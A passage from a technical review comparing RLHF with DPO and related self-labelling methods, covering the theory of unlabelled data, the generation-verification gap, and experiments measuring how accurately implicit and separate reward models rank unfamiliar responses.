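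Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that similar limits hold for all learning problems unless the learner can make strong assumptions about the labels. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) reported a contrary result in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*. How much unlabelled data can help seems to depend on the set of rules the learner chooses from.

Unlabelled data can help much more when the distribution of inputs is informative about the labels. The usual assumption is that inputs form clusters and that the right answer changes little within a cluster. *Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) shows that, under this assumption, unlabelled examples help when they are dense enough to reveal the gap between clusters and the labelled examples are not. If the clusters are far apart, the labelled examples already reveal them and unlabelled ones add nothing. If the gap is smaller than the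 spacing between unlabelled examples, the unlabelled examples cannot reveal it either.

The gain can then be large. For a smooth function of four variables, for example, their formulas give an error that shrinks as n^(−1/2) with n labels when the learner can distinguish the clusters, and as n^(−1/4) when it cannot. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labels would give an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1. But the guarantee requires far more than n⁸ unlabelled examples, which is 10³² here.

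The assumption can also mislead a learner when it is only roughly true. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two overlapping bell curves of different widths, one for each label. A learner that puts the boundary where inputs are rarest misclassifies about 21% of cases, while the best boundary misclassifies about 17%. With enough labels, a learner that ignored the unlabelled data would do better.

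In preference training, the equivalent would be prompts whose distribution indicated which responses people like. For example, messages about bereavement might form a cluster in which they all call for the same gentle tone. The standard RLHF pipeline does not use such patterns to learn the reward, because the reward model finishes training before any new prompts arrive. Pretraining has probably already taught the network much of this structure, whether it is then trained with DPO or RLHF.

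These classical results assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the learner will face. If users start sending a different kind of prompt, that assumption fails, and the limits that Ben-David and colleagues proved do not apply. A sample of the new prompts then shows where the policy has to perform well.

### Why a reward model might help anyway

Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one, to explain why RLHF often performs better. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier than completing one. A reward model has to recognise good responses, while a policy has to produce them.

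They give a maze as an example. To learn an accurate reward, a model needs to see some paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, judged better than paths that don't. The rule is the same wherever the path runs. To learn the best policy directly from comparisons, the model would need enough of them to establish the best direction at every cell, which is 400 separate choices in a maze of 20 by 20 cells. Once the reward model has learned the rule, an agent can learn those choices by practising in the maze, with no more human judgements. The agent could not learn without these practice runs, which are unlabelled data, but all its information about the goal comes from the reward model.

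This kind of argument usually assumes that there are fewer possible reward functions than policies, so fewer examples are enough to find the right one. Here, the reward model and the policy are networks of about the same size and can represent about as many functions, so that assumption fails. Swamy and colleagues answer that neural networks seem to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent either. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will find a simple approximation to it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then returns the best policy for that approximation. The full pipeline therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

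A further theorem makes this precise. Let R_sim be the set of simple reward functions, and suppose that reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy for any reward it is given. Then RLHF produces the policy that fits the comparisons best among those that are optimal for some reward in R_sim. If another of these policies fitted the comparisons better, its implicit reward, which is also assumed to be in R_sim, would have fitted them better than the learned reward, and would have been learned instead. DPO could get the same result by searching only these policies, but the only known way to impose that restriction is to learn a simple reward first.

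The data processing inequality still holds. In this account, RLHF's advantage comes from a bias toward simple rewards, which helps only if people's preferences are simple in the relevant sense. Swamy and colleagues conclude that two-stage training needs less labelled data than DPO. On their account, this bias would be the reason, regardless of the number of unlabelled prompts.

DPO learns a reward too, so it might seem to benefit from the same bias. The difficulty is that its reward is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token, the word or part of a word that the model generates at each step. The probability of a token has to reflect everything that could follow it. For the setting without a reference policy, the value of choosing token a after the text s is

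Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all complete responses that begin with s followed by a. Suppose the response is a completed Sudoku grid and the reward is high for valid grids. The reward function only has to check rows, columns and boxes. To assign the right probability to the first digit, however, the policy has to know how many valid grids begin with it. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy, and DPO has to learn the complicated policy directly.

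An objection to this last step is that a model can learn to verify answers through its implicit reward without learning to generate them, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves.

### Tests of the explanation

Swamy and colleagues first checked whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. They trained Pythia reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used them for best-of-N sampling from policies of various sizes. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did not do noticeably better. This is consistent with judging a summary taking little capacity, but the number of comparisons might instead have limited all the reward models equally.

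Size mattered much more in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which trained language models to judge a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers to reasoning problems. Training improved the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10% but hardly improved a judge of the policy's own size, and using that smaller judge as the reward model did not improve the policy. Recognising a good answer to these problems was evidently too hard for the small model. The larger judge may also have succeeded because it had learned more in pretraining, in which case it added information that the policy lacked.

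The other tests checked the prediction that online DPO should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. One way to make them equally hard is to make writing easier. If a response were only one token long, there would be no later tokens to plan for, and one could calculate the best policy directly from the rewards of the possible tokens. Swamy and colleagues approximated this with two-word summaries, limited to 5 tokens instead of the usual 53. GPT-4o wrote and judged the pairs of summaries, and also judged the final results. A round of online DPO after ordinary DPO raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point, whereas it had clearly helped in their earlier experiments.

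Another experiment made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. The reference is not part of the prompt, so a reward model can score summaries accurately only by memorising what the references contain. A policy with the same knowledge could write out the reference. Online DPO brought no improvement either. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its limit.

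Both results match the theory's predictions in unusual cases, which gives it some support. But each test changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing summaries. Two-word summaries may differ so little in quality that there was little left to gain. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have failed to learn the references, which would make its labels nearly random and useless under any theory. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how accurately the reward models ranked new summaries in each task.

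### When the equivalence fails

The equivalence theorems assume that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. Shi and colleagues examine what happens when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, or both. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so any remaining difference between the methods comes from what the networks can represent. They measure success by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

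Three responses, A, B and C, are enough to show how either method can do worse than the other. A and B each have a true reward of 2, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference policy generates each response a third of the time. People split evenly between A and B, and usually prefer either to C.

Suppose the policy is limited so that its implicit reward for C is always exactly halfway between those for A and B. Raising A above C then pushes B below C by the same amount. The comparisons pull equally in both directions, so DPO leaves all three responses at a third each. RLHF with an accurate reward model can achieve a high expected reward by generating A nearly all the time. This avoids C, and giving up B loses no reward. If the KL penalty is small, this is clearly better, with an expected reward close to 2 instead of 1.33.

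Now suppose that the reward model has this limitation and the policy has none. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, for the same reason that DPO did before. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves the policy at the reference policy, which generates C a third of the time. DPO can fit the comparisons exactly, and with β = 1 its policy generates C only 6% of the time. Here, passing the comparisons through a reward model has destroyed information, as the data processing inequality allows.

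The table gives the results in general.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal, and both optimal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better | Equal if both can represent the same reward functions; otherwise either can win |

In the bottom-right case, Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO can beat both methods even when the reward model and the policy are equally limited. A limited model cannot fit every preference accurately, and fitting it to responses it currently generates can work better than fitting it to old ones. But their online DPO receives labels that follow people's true preferences, so the result shows a benefit of additional labelled data and does not establish that a reward model's own labels would help in the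 same way.

It isn't obvious which cell of the table describes language models. InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy, which might suggest that the reward model is the weaker part. But a policy's function is harder to learn, so Shi and colleagues think a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. They argue that when both fall short, the outcome depends on whether the separate reward model or DPO's implicit reward is more accurate.

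They tested the classification with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a dataset of safety prompts. A separate model of harmlessness served as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. These results fit the theory, but in the tests with a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward, which no developer has.

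### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Shi and colleagues also construct an example in which both methods can represent the truth, but DPO needs more comparisons to find it. Each response has two tokens, and d features describe each choice. One part of the reward depends only on the first token and involves only k of those features, where k is much smaller than d. Another part depends on both tokens.

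A reward model can take advantage of the fact that most features of the first token are irrelevant. A policy can't, because its probability for the first token also has to include the value of the second tokens that could follow, and this value can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of the learned reward differences shrinks roughly as

(k log d)/n for the reward model, and d/n for DPO.

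If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first expression is 345/n and the second is 1,000/n. Ignoring constants, DPO then needs about three times as many comparisons. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which an effective reward model needed 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained network's features, so 5% is plausible.

The reward model's fast rate requires a learning method restricted to k features, which in general means searching through a huge number of combinations. For a more practical method that penalises large weights, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks as √((k log d)/n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d². With a million comparisons in the example above, the restricted method's error would be about 0.0003, DPO's would be 0.001, and the bound for the practical method would be 0.019, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the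 restricted method. Developers use neither method to train reward models for language models. They use ordinary gradient descent, so the argument still relies on networks tending to learn simple functions without being made to.

There is some evidence that a separate reward model helps when comparisons are scarce. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using separate sets of judgements of overall quality and of safety. All the models fitted at least 85% of their training data. As the number of comparisons fell, the separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both kinds of judgement.

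If the advantage comes only from needing fewer comparisons, it should shrink and eventually vanish as comparisons accumulate. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training on different fractions of the TL;DR comparisons, and found that online DPO stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead throughout. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. But the gap would also be steady if the model being trained could not represent the best policy, and then more comparisons would not close it.

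## The view that direct methods can label the data themselves

If a DPO-trained policy's implicit reward ranks new responses well enough, developers don't need a separate reward model, even to use unlabelled data. Researchers have tried several sources of labels that don't require such a model, including the implicit reward itself, a cut-off on the policy's own probabilities, and the relative sizes of the models that wrote the responses.

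### Ranking fresh responses by implicit reward

DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, starts from a policy that has already had one round of DPO and repeats four steps:

1. Generate 16 responses to each prompt with the current policy.
2. Score each response by its implicit reward, minus a penalty for length.
3. Make the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser.
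4. Mix these pairs with some of the original labelled pairs and run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as the new reference.

DICE penalises length because the raw implicit reward strongly favours long answers. Without the penalty, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, while UltraFeedback, the labelled dataset in these experiments, has almost no such bias. DICE subtracts a fixed amount per character and searches for the amount that brings the average length difference closest to zero. It also keeps old labelled pairs in the training data to stop the policy from drifting as it trains on its own mistakes. An equal mixture of old and new pairs worked best.

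The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Two rounds of DICE raised this rate from 12.69% to 20.71% for a policy based on Mistral 7B, and from 18.20% to 27.55% for one based on Llama 3 8B. Two more rounds of DPO on the old pairs raised the Llama policy to 22.5% at best and dropped the Mistral policy below 5%, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

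Much of the improvement comes from the length penalty, though. In the first round on the Mistral policy, self-labelled pairs gave a win rate of 13.32% without the penalty, barely above the starting point, and 18.88% with it. Mixing in the old pairs raised this to 19.03%. The penalty adds outside knowledge that length deserves no credit, and the benchmark makes a similar adjustment. Even without the penalty, the raw win rate rose from 10.71% to 15.37%, so the implicit reward also contributed something.

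All of DICE's prompts came from the labelled dataset, so the experiments tested new responses to old prompts. They didn't include new prompts like the post about the lost dog. The gains also stopped after about three rounds.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* also compares the implicit reward with separate reward models as a labeller, using 500 pairs of the policy's own responses and GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. A reward model trained from the same starting network on the same 60,000 comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and another reward model, trained on 555,000 comparisons, agreed on 65.6%.

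The first of these results is the opposite of what we would expect if a reward is easier to learn separately, as Swamy and colleagues argue. With 500 pairs, the 7-point gap is probably too large to be chance, although the 4-point gap over the larger reward model could be. But the test covers only one reward model trained with default settings. Both labellers had already trained on the test's prompts, and the responses came from the policy whose implicit reward was being tested. Nobody trained a policy on the reward model's labels to see whether DICE's policy would beat it.

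### What another round can change

It is easy to work out what self-labelling does when DPO fits its data exactly. Let r̂ be the implicit reward after the first round, so that the policy π₁(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β). Now let r̂ label new pairs, choosing each winner with its Bradley–Terry probability, and run DPO again with π₁ as the reference. The same formula gives the new optimum:

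π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(2r̂(x, y)/β)

This is exactly the policy that DPO would have produced from the original comparisons with β halved. In the earlier example of two summaries, the reference policy generates A 20% of the time and people prefer A in four comparisons out of five. The first round of DPO raises A's probability to 50%. A self-labelled round raises it to 80%, and another to 94%. The ranking of the two summaries never changes, and each round only makes the higher-ranked one more probable. If the first round had ranked them wrongly, the later rounds would have strengthened the error just as fast.

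This fits the data processing inequality, since the new labels add no information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the old ones. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of such loops, likewise describes them as moving probability toward responses that were already likely under the model.

But a weaker KL penalty does not fully explain DICE's gain. One of its baselines also updated the reference model after each round, which loosens the penalty in much the same way, but kept training on the old pairs. This baseline reached 22.5% with Llama and collapsed with Mistral. Real networks do not fit their data exactly, and fresh responses let DPO correct the policy's probabilities on the text it now generates.

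### Spreading a few labels over new prompts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, applied self-labelling to prompts that had no labelled pairs. They first trained a policy with DPO on 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs, or 3.3% of the dataset. From the rest they used only the prompts, in three rounds of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. In each round the policy generated two responses per prompt, the implicit reward determined which was preferred, and DPO updated the policy.

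Some of these labels must be wrong, so Kim and colleagues softened the least certain 10%. For those pairs, the loss gives a weight of 0.9 to the chosen order and 0.1 to the reverse. To find them, the researchers extrapolated from the reference policy through the current one to approximate a policy trained with a weaker KL penalty, then selected the pairs on which that approximated policy was least confident.

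DPO on the 2,000 labelled pairs alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 9.03%, and the full method reached 15.39%. Zephyr, a DPO model trained from the same base with every UltraFeedback label, reached 11.75%. Most of the gain came from the self-labelled data, since the method reached 14.41% without the softening. The answers also grew from about 1,800 characters after the initial DPO to 2,750 after two rounds, which probably inflated the raw win rate of 21.13%.

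Kim and colleagues added new prompts and new responses together in this experiment, so their effects cannot be separated. Separating them would have required a run that kept generating responses to the original 2,000 prompts. The method also gave a small improvement without any preference labels. Starting from an instruction-tuned Mistral model, with the untuned base model as the reference, it raised the length-controlled rate from 10.14% to 11.59%. The implicit reward in that run reflected what the model had learned from instruction tuning.

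For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran the same iterative procedure with labels from PairRM, an existing model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and reached 11.87%. They suggest that PairRM fell behind because it stayed fixed while the policy's responses moved away from the data PairRM was trained on, whereas the implicit reward was updated every round. But those updates used the implicit reward's own labels, so they added no new judgements of the unfamiliar responses.

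PairRM was also trained on different data. Its roughly 500,000 comparisons came from six datasets, including UltraFeedback, but two-thirds came from summaries and an older set of assistant dialogues. A reward model trained on the same 2,000 pairs would have been a better comparison. The gap was smaller in a more controlled test, in which each labeller supplied one round of labels to the same partly trained policy. That policy started at 10.57% and reached 15.08% with the implicit reward and 13.57% with PairRM. It reached only 12.83% when the labels came from the policy's raw probabilities, without dividing by the reference policy's.

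### One threshold for single responses

The methods described so far need two responses to each prompt. A developer may also have thousands of prompts with only one answer each. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSPO, a method for using these answers without generating new ones. SSPO labels each answer as a winner or a loser.

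SSPO takes its reward from SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

This is β times the average log-probability per token. During training, SSPO estimates how the rewards of winning and losing responses are distributed in the labelled pairs, and looks for the threshold δ that would misclassify the fewest of them. An unpaired response with a reward above δ counts as a winner, and one below it as a loser. Its loss is

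−log σ(r − δ) for a winner, and −log σ(δ − r) for a loser,

as if someone had compared the response with an imaginary one that scored exactly δ. Training raises the probability of the supposed winners and lowers that of the supposed losers. The push is strongest at the threshold, where the labels are least certain, and falls to about a quarter of that strength at a distance of 2.

The schedule starts with the labelled pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the unpaired responses. After τ steps, the labelled loss has weight exp(−λτ) and the unpaired loss has the rest. With λ at 0.001, the labelled weight falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. It never drops below the labelled share of the data, which is 3% when the labelled pairs are 1% of UltraFeedback.

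Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. If the rewards of winning and losing responses have tails no heavier than a bell curve's and their averages are far enough apart, then with high probability some threshold separates every winner in the labelled data from every loser. With 611 pairs (1% of UltraFeedback), equal spreads and 95% confidence, the averages would have to be nine standard deviations apart. A reward that separated them this well would almost never rank a pair wrongly, whereas the labellers in the DICE comparison agreed with GPT-4o on 62% to 70% of pairs.

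A single threshold also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, but pairwise data would fit equally well if a constant were added to every score for one prompt. SSPO's reward has a definite level because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, but that level depends heavily on how predictable the answer is. With β at 10, as in the experiments, a plain factual answer with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token would score −1. A dull poem at −1.4 would score −14, and a better, more surprising one at −1.5 would score −15. A threshold of −8 would label the factual answer a winner and both poems losers, regardless of what people thought of them. The labelled comparisons don't prevent this, since they only compare answers to the same prompt.

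### How much plain imitation explains

SSPO's main result is that it beats other methods given 10% of UltraFeedback while using only 1% plus unpaired data. With Mistral 7B, SSPO used 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%. The best baseline with ten times as many labelled pairs, Spread Preference Annotation, reached 19.1%. The result did not hold for Llama 3 8B, where SSPO scored 14.8% with 1% of the labels and the baseline KTO scored 16.7% with 10%.

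Plain DPO was not trained on the UltraChat answers, and good answers could help simply as examples to copy. Lee and colleagues tested this by training both DPO and SimPO with ordinary imitation of every unpaired answer added. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Mistral.

| Share of labels used | DPO | DPO with imitation | SimPO with imitation | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.0% | 26.5% | 25.1% | 26.7% |
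| 10% | 18.0% | 29.5% | 27.3% | 30.0% |

Imitation accounts for 9.5 of the 9.7 points by which SSPO beats DPO in the first row, and for 11.5 of the 12 points in the second. The remaining differences are well within the sampling error of a benchmark with 805 prompts. SSPO beats SimPO with imitation, which uses the same reward as SSPO, by 1.6 to 2.7 points, so the pseudo-labels may have some value there. Lee and colleagues say the pseudo-labels separate good unpaired answers from bad ones, but one of their examples looks more like copying. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model gave a numbered list of steps much like an UltraChat answer about the same task.

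One of their toy experiments is also hard to reconcile with the idea that SSPO spreads information from the labels. They swapped half of the labels at random, which left no information about which kind of response wins. SSPO still reached 76% accuracy with ten labelled pairs, but only 56% with 100. The 76% must have come from luck or from regularities in the unpaired data.

### Direct training with a separate labeller

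An earlier method shows that "direct" can mean two different things. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, worked mainly on control tasks such as making a simulated robot walk or a robotic hand turn a pen. They had between 100 and 500 human comparisons of short clips for each task, and a much larger set of recorded behaviour without any. Their method, DPPO, trains the policy to act more like the preferred clip than like the other. With d(π, clip) as the average distance between the policy's actions and those in a clip, the basic loss is

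−log σ( d(π, losing clip) − d(π, winning clip) )

This is the DPO loss with the negative distance in place of the implicit reward. As with DPO, the policy can lower the loss by moving away from both clips, as long as it moves further from the losing one. An and colleagues discourage this by giving the losing distance a smaller weight.

DPPO has no reward model. It labels the recorded behaviour with a preference predictor, a separate network trained on the human comparisons to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. The predictor also learns from unlabelled clips. An extra term in its loss encourages it to predict equal preference for two clips that overlap almost completely, because without that term it could predict a strong preference between nearly identical clips. The trained predictor then labels random pairs of clips from the large dataset, and the policy trains on those labels.

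The strongest reward-based baseline used the same comparisons to learn a reward for every moment of a clip, then ran offline reinforcement learning with that reward. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, DPPO averaged 78.8 on walking and running tasks, against 67.8 for the baseline. On the pen tasks it scored 75.7 against 48.0, and also beat the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained with the true reward, which scored 52.6. On kitchen tasks it scored 51.0 against 44.1, but An and colleagues removed most of that lead by adding the same overlap term to the baseline's reward model, which raised the baseline's score to 49.4.

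DPPO leaves out the reward for each moment. That matters in control, where a comparison of two clips gives little information about which moments made one better. A reward model for language usually gives a single score to a whole response, so DPPO leaves out less there. In a small language experiment, An and colleagues trained a predictor on 161,000 comparisons and used it to train one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with DPPO and another with PPO. PPO used the predictor's output as its reward, so the predictor was in effect a reward model. People preferred the DPPO model to the original in 69.7% of 300 trials and the PPO model to the original in 66.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

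DPPO therefore updates the policy directly but gets its labels from a separate model, as does online DPO with a reward model. DICE and Spread Preference Annotation label the data and update the policy without a separate model, so only results from methods like these are evidence on whether one is needed.

### Labels from the sizes of the models

Labels can also come from a simple rule about which model wrote each response. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model and its 1.5-billion sibling answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer the winner, without judging individual pairs. They then used DPO on these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that started out about as good as the 3-billion model.

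The 271,000 prompts came from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe that uses responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. The policy's average score across 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the size-based pairs and to 63.0 with the Tülu 3 pairs. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling all of them with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than the rule's 63.4.

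The policy could learn from answers no better than its own because DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in each pair. In a test with bold section headings, a model that normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer wrote 4.4 after imitating answers with three. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1. DPO can therefore carry a preference far beyond its examples, with very bad results when the preference is too crude.

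Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. A student and two teachers each sort inputs into two classes, and each classifier's accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.6 and the teachers' are 0.3 and 0.1, which makes them right 70%, 60% and 53% of the time. Training toward the stronger teacher's labels and away from the weaker one's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's errors, so a short period of training improves the student's accuracy.

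How much this helps depends on whether the teachers make similar errors. If their errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points in this example, and training much longer makes the student worse than it was at the start. If the teachers' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, most of their errors cancel and the student can gain about 3 percentage points. Two models from the same family are likely to share errors, which may be part of why the recipe works.

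Training on pairs of answers that differ in quality does not always improve the policy. When the pairs preferred a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter sibling, training made the policy worse than before. Both answers were far better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Gains from a larger quality difference also levelled off once the two models' answers differed by about 0.55 on a five-point scale.

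Delta learning is strong evidence that DPO can use unlabelled prompts without a reward model or an expensive judge. It is weaker evidence that a policy can label data for itself, because the labels depend on outside knowledge that one model is better than another, and both models had already gone through their developers' training. Geng and colleagues came closer to self-labelling when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model, but its average score on eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3.

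### Outside judgement in later methods

Work from 2026 mostly treats pure self-labelling as too fragile to rely on. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says that it scales well but lists spurious rewards, bias and poor calibration among its faults. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that if all of a model's attempts at a problem contain the same mistake, a reward drawn from those attempts will reinforce it. The paper proposes taking the reward from a model in a different family, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

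Other methods keep the self-labelling but base it partly on something outside the policy. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) gets one answer per prompt from a stronger teacher and treats it as a good example. The small model then judges its own candidates using that answer as a reference, which uses the teacher far less than having it score every candidate.

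*DeDPO* (2026), a method for image generators, combines a small set of human comparisons with a larger set labelled by a cheap but fallible AI annotator. Treating both kinds of label alike would bias the training loss wherever the annotator differs systematically from people, so DeDPO corrects for that bias. The usual correction is to compare the two kinds of label on pairs that have both, and adjust the loss by the average difference. Adding unlabelled pairs doesn't improve the estimate of this difference, because its accuracy depends on how many pairs people have judged.

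## Whether a separate reward model labels unfamiliar data more accurately

Self-labelling can match a separate reward model only if the implicit reward ranks new responses just as accurately. Researchers usually measure accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so random guessing would give 50%.

Early results favoured separate reward models over the implicit reward. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and used it to evaluate more than 80 models. On older test sets of human preferences, the separate reward model Starling-RM-34B had an average accuracy of 71%, compared with 53% for the implicit reward of Tülu 2 70B, a DPO-trained model twice its size. But the two models were trained on different comparisons, which alone could explain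 the gap.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed this difference by training both kinds of scorer on the same comparisons, from the same starting model. They used three instruction-tuned models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and six preference datasets. They trained each scorer on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4; HH-RLHF, in which people judged an assistant's replies; or Chatbot Arena, in which people compared two chatbots' answers. They then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other five datasets. The table averages their results over the three models.

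| Training data | Familiar: implicit | Familiar: separate | Unfamiliar: implicit | Unfamiliar: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

Both scorers were about 77% accurate overall on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, both dropped by more than ten percentage points, and the implicit reward dropped further. The separate reward model was more accurate on average on unfamiliar data in all nine combinations of model and training set, including four in which the implicit reward had been ahead on familiar data. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

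Three points is a larger difference than it sounds. People disagree so often about the pairs in HH-RLHF and TL;DR that accuracy on such test sets cannot rise much above 60% to 70%, according to Lambert and colleagues. If the ceiling is 70%, a perfect scorer would beat random guessing by only 20 points. Some of the drop in both scorers' accuracy may also reflect the tastes of different judges, which neither scorer could have learned from its training data.

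The separate reward model was not always more accurate. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, DPO's implicit reward was about a point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another set of chatbot answers. When Gemma 2B was trained on HH-RLHF, the separate reward model was five points more accurate on Nectar.

### Changing the prompts or the responses

The six datasets differ in their prompts, responses and judges, so Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests with Gemma 2B, and the separate reward model was more accurate in both. To test prompt shift, a change in the kind of prompts, they trained the scorers on TL;DR's Reddit summaries and then had them rank summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same annotators had judged both sets of summaries. To test response shift, a change in where the responses come from, they trained the scorers on UltraFeedback and then had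 them rank new answers to its held-out prompts. Llama 3 8B wrote these answers before and after online DPO, and GPT-4 judged them.

The response test resembles what happens when a policy generates new answers to old prompts. The prompt test does not fully isolate the effect of new prompts, because changing the prompts also changed the responses. A summary of a news article uses different words from a summary of a quarrel with a flatmate.

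Lin and colleagues then tested whether the difference in accuracy affects the policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which gave it a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4. They then ran two rounds of online DPO on a different set of prompts, with eight responses to each. The win rate rose to 13.86% when the separate reward model labelled the responses and to 11.13% when the implicit reward did, so self-labelling produced a little over a quarter of the improvement.

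This is the most direct evidence in the study, but it comes from a single model with 2 billion parameters, and each win rate is uncertain by about a point. The self-labelling was also basic. It used a fixed implicit reward from the first DPO policy and lacked the length penalty that accounted for much of DICE's gain.

### How the network's output becomes a score

The two scorers can share their data, loss function and starting network, so it is odd that they differ at all. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Razin, Lin and colleagues, traces the difference to the last step, in which the network's output becomes a score. (The Lin here is Yong Lin, who also led the 2024 study.)

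At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. A separate reward model takes the representation h(x, y) at the end of the response and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An ordinary language model instead has a list of weights for every token in its vocabulary. At each position, it multiplies the hidden representation by each list to get the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the response and subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities for the same tokens.

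Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a pair (x, y_w, y_l) changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. To keep the algebra manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and trained only the last layer. For the separate reward model, the change is

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = ηg · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)]

where η is the size of the step and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The new response's score rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. Its wording matters only through that representation. Pretrained networks tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so a lesson learned from "yes" can carry over to "sure".

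The implicit reward's change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in a training response. To a close approximation,

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = ηgβ² · [ Σ ρ_kl(y_w) h̄_k · h_l − Σ ρ_kl(y_l) h̄_k · h_l ]

Here h̄_k is the representation just before token k of the new response, and h_l is the one just before token l of the winner in the first sum and of the loser in the second. The coefficient ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

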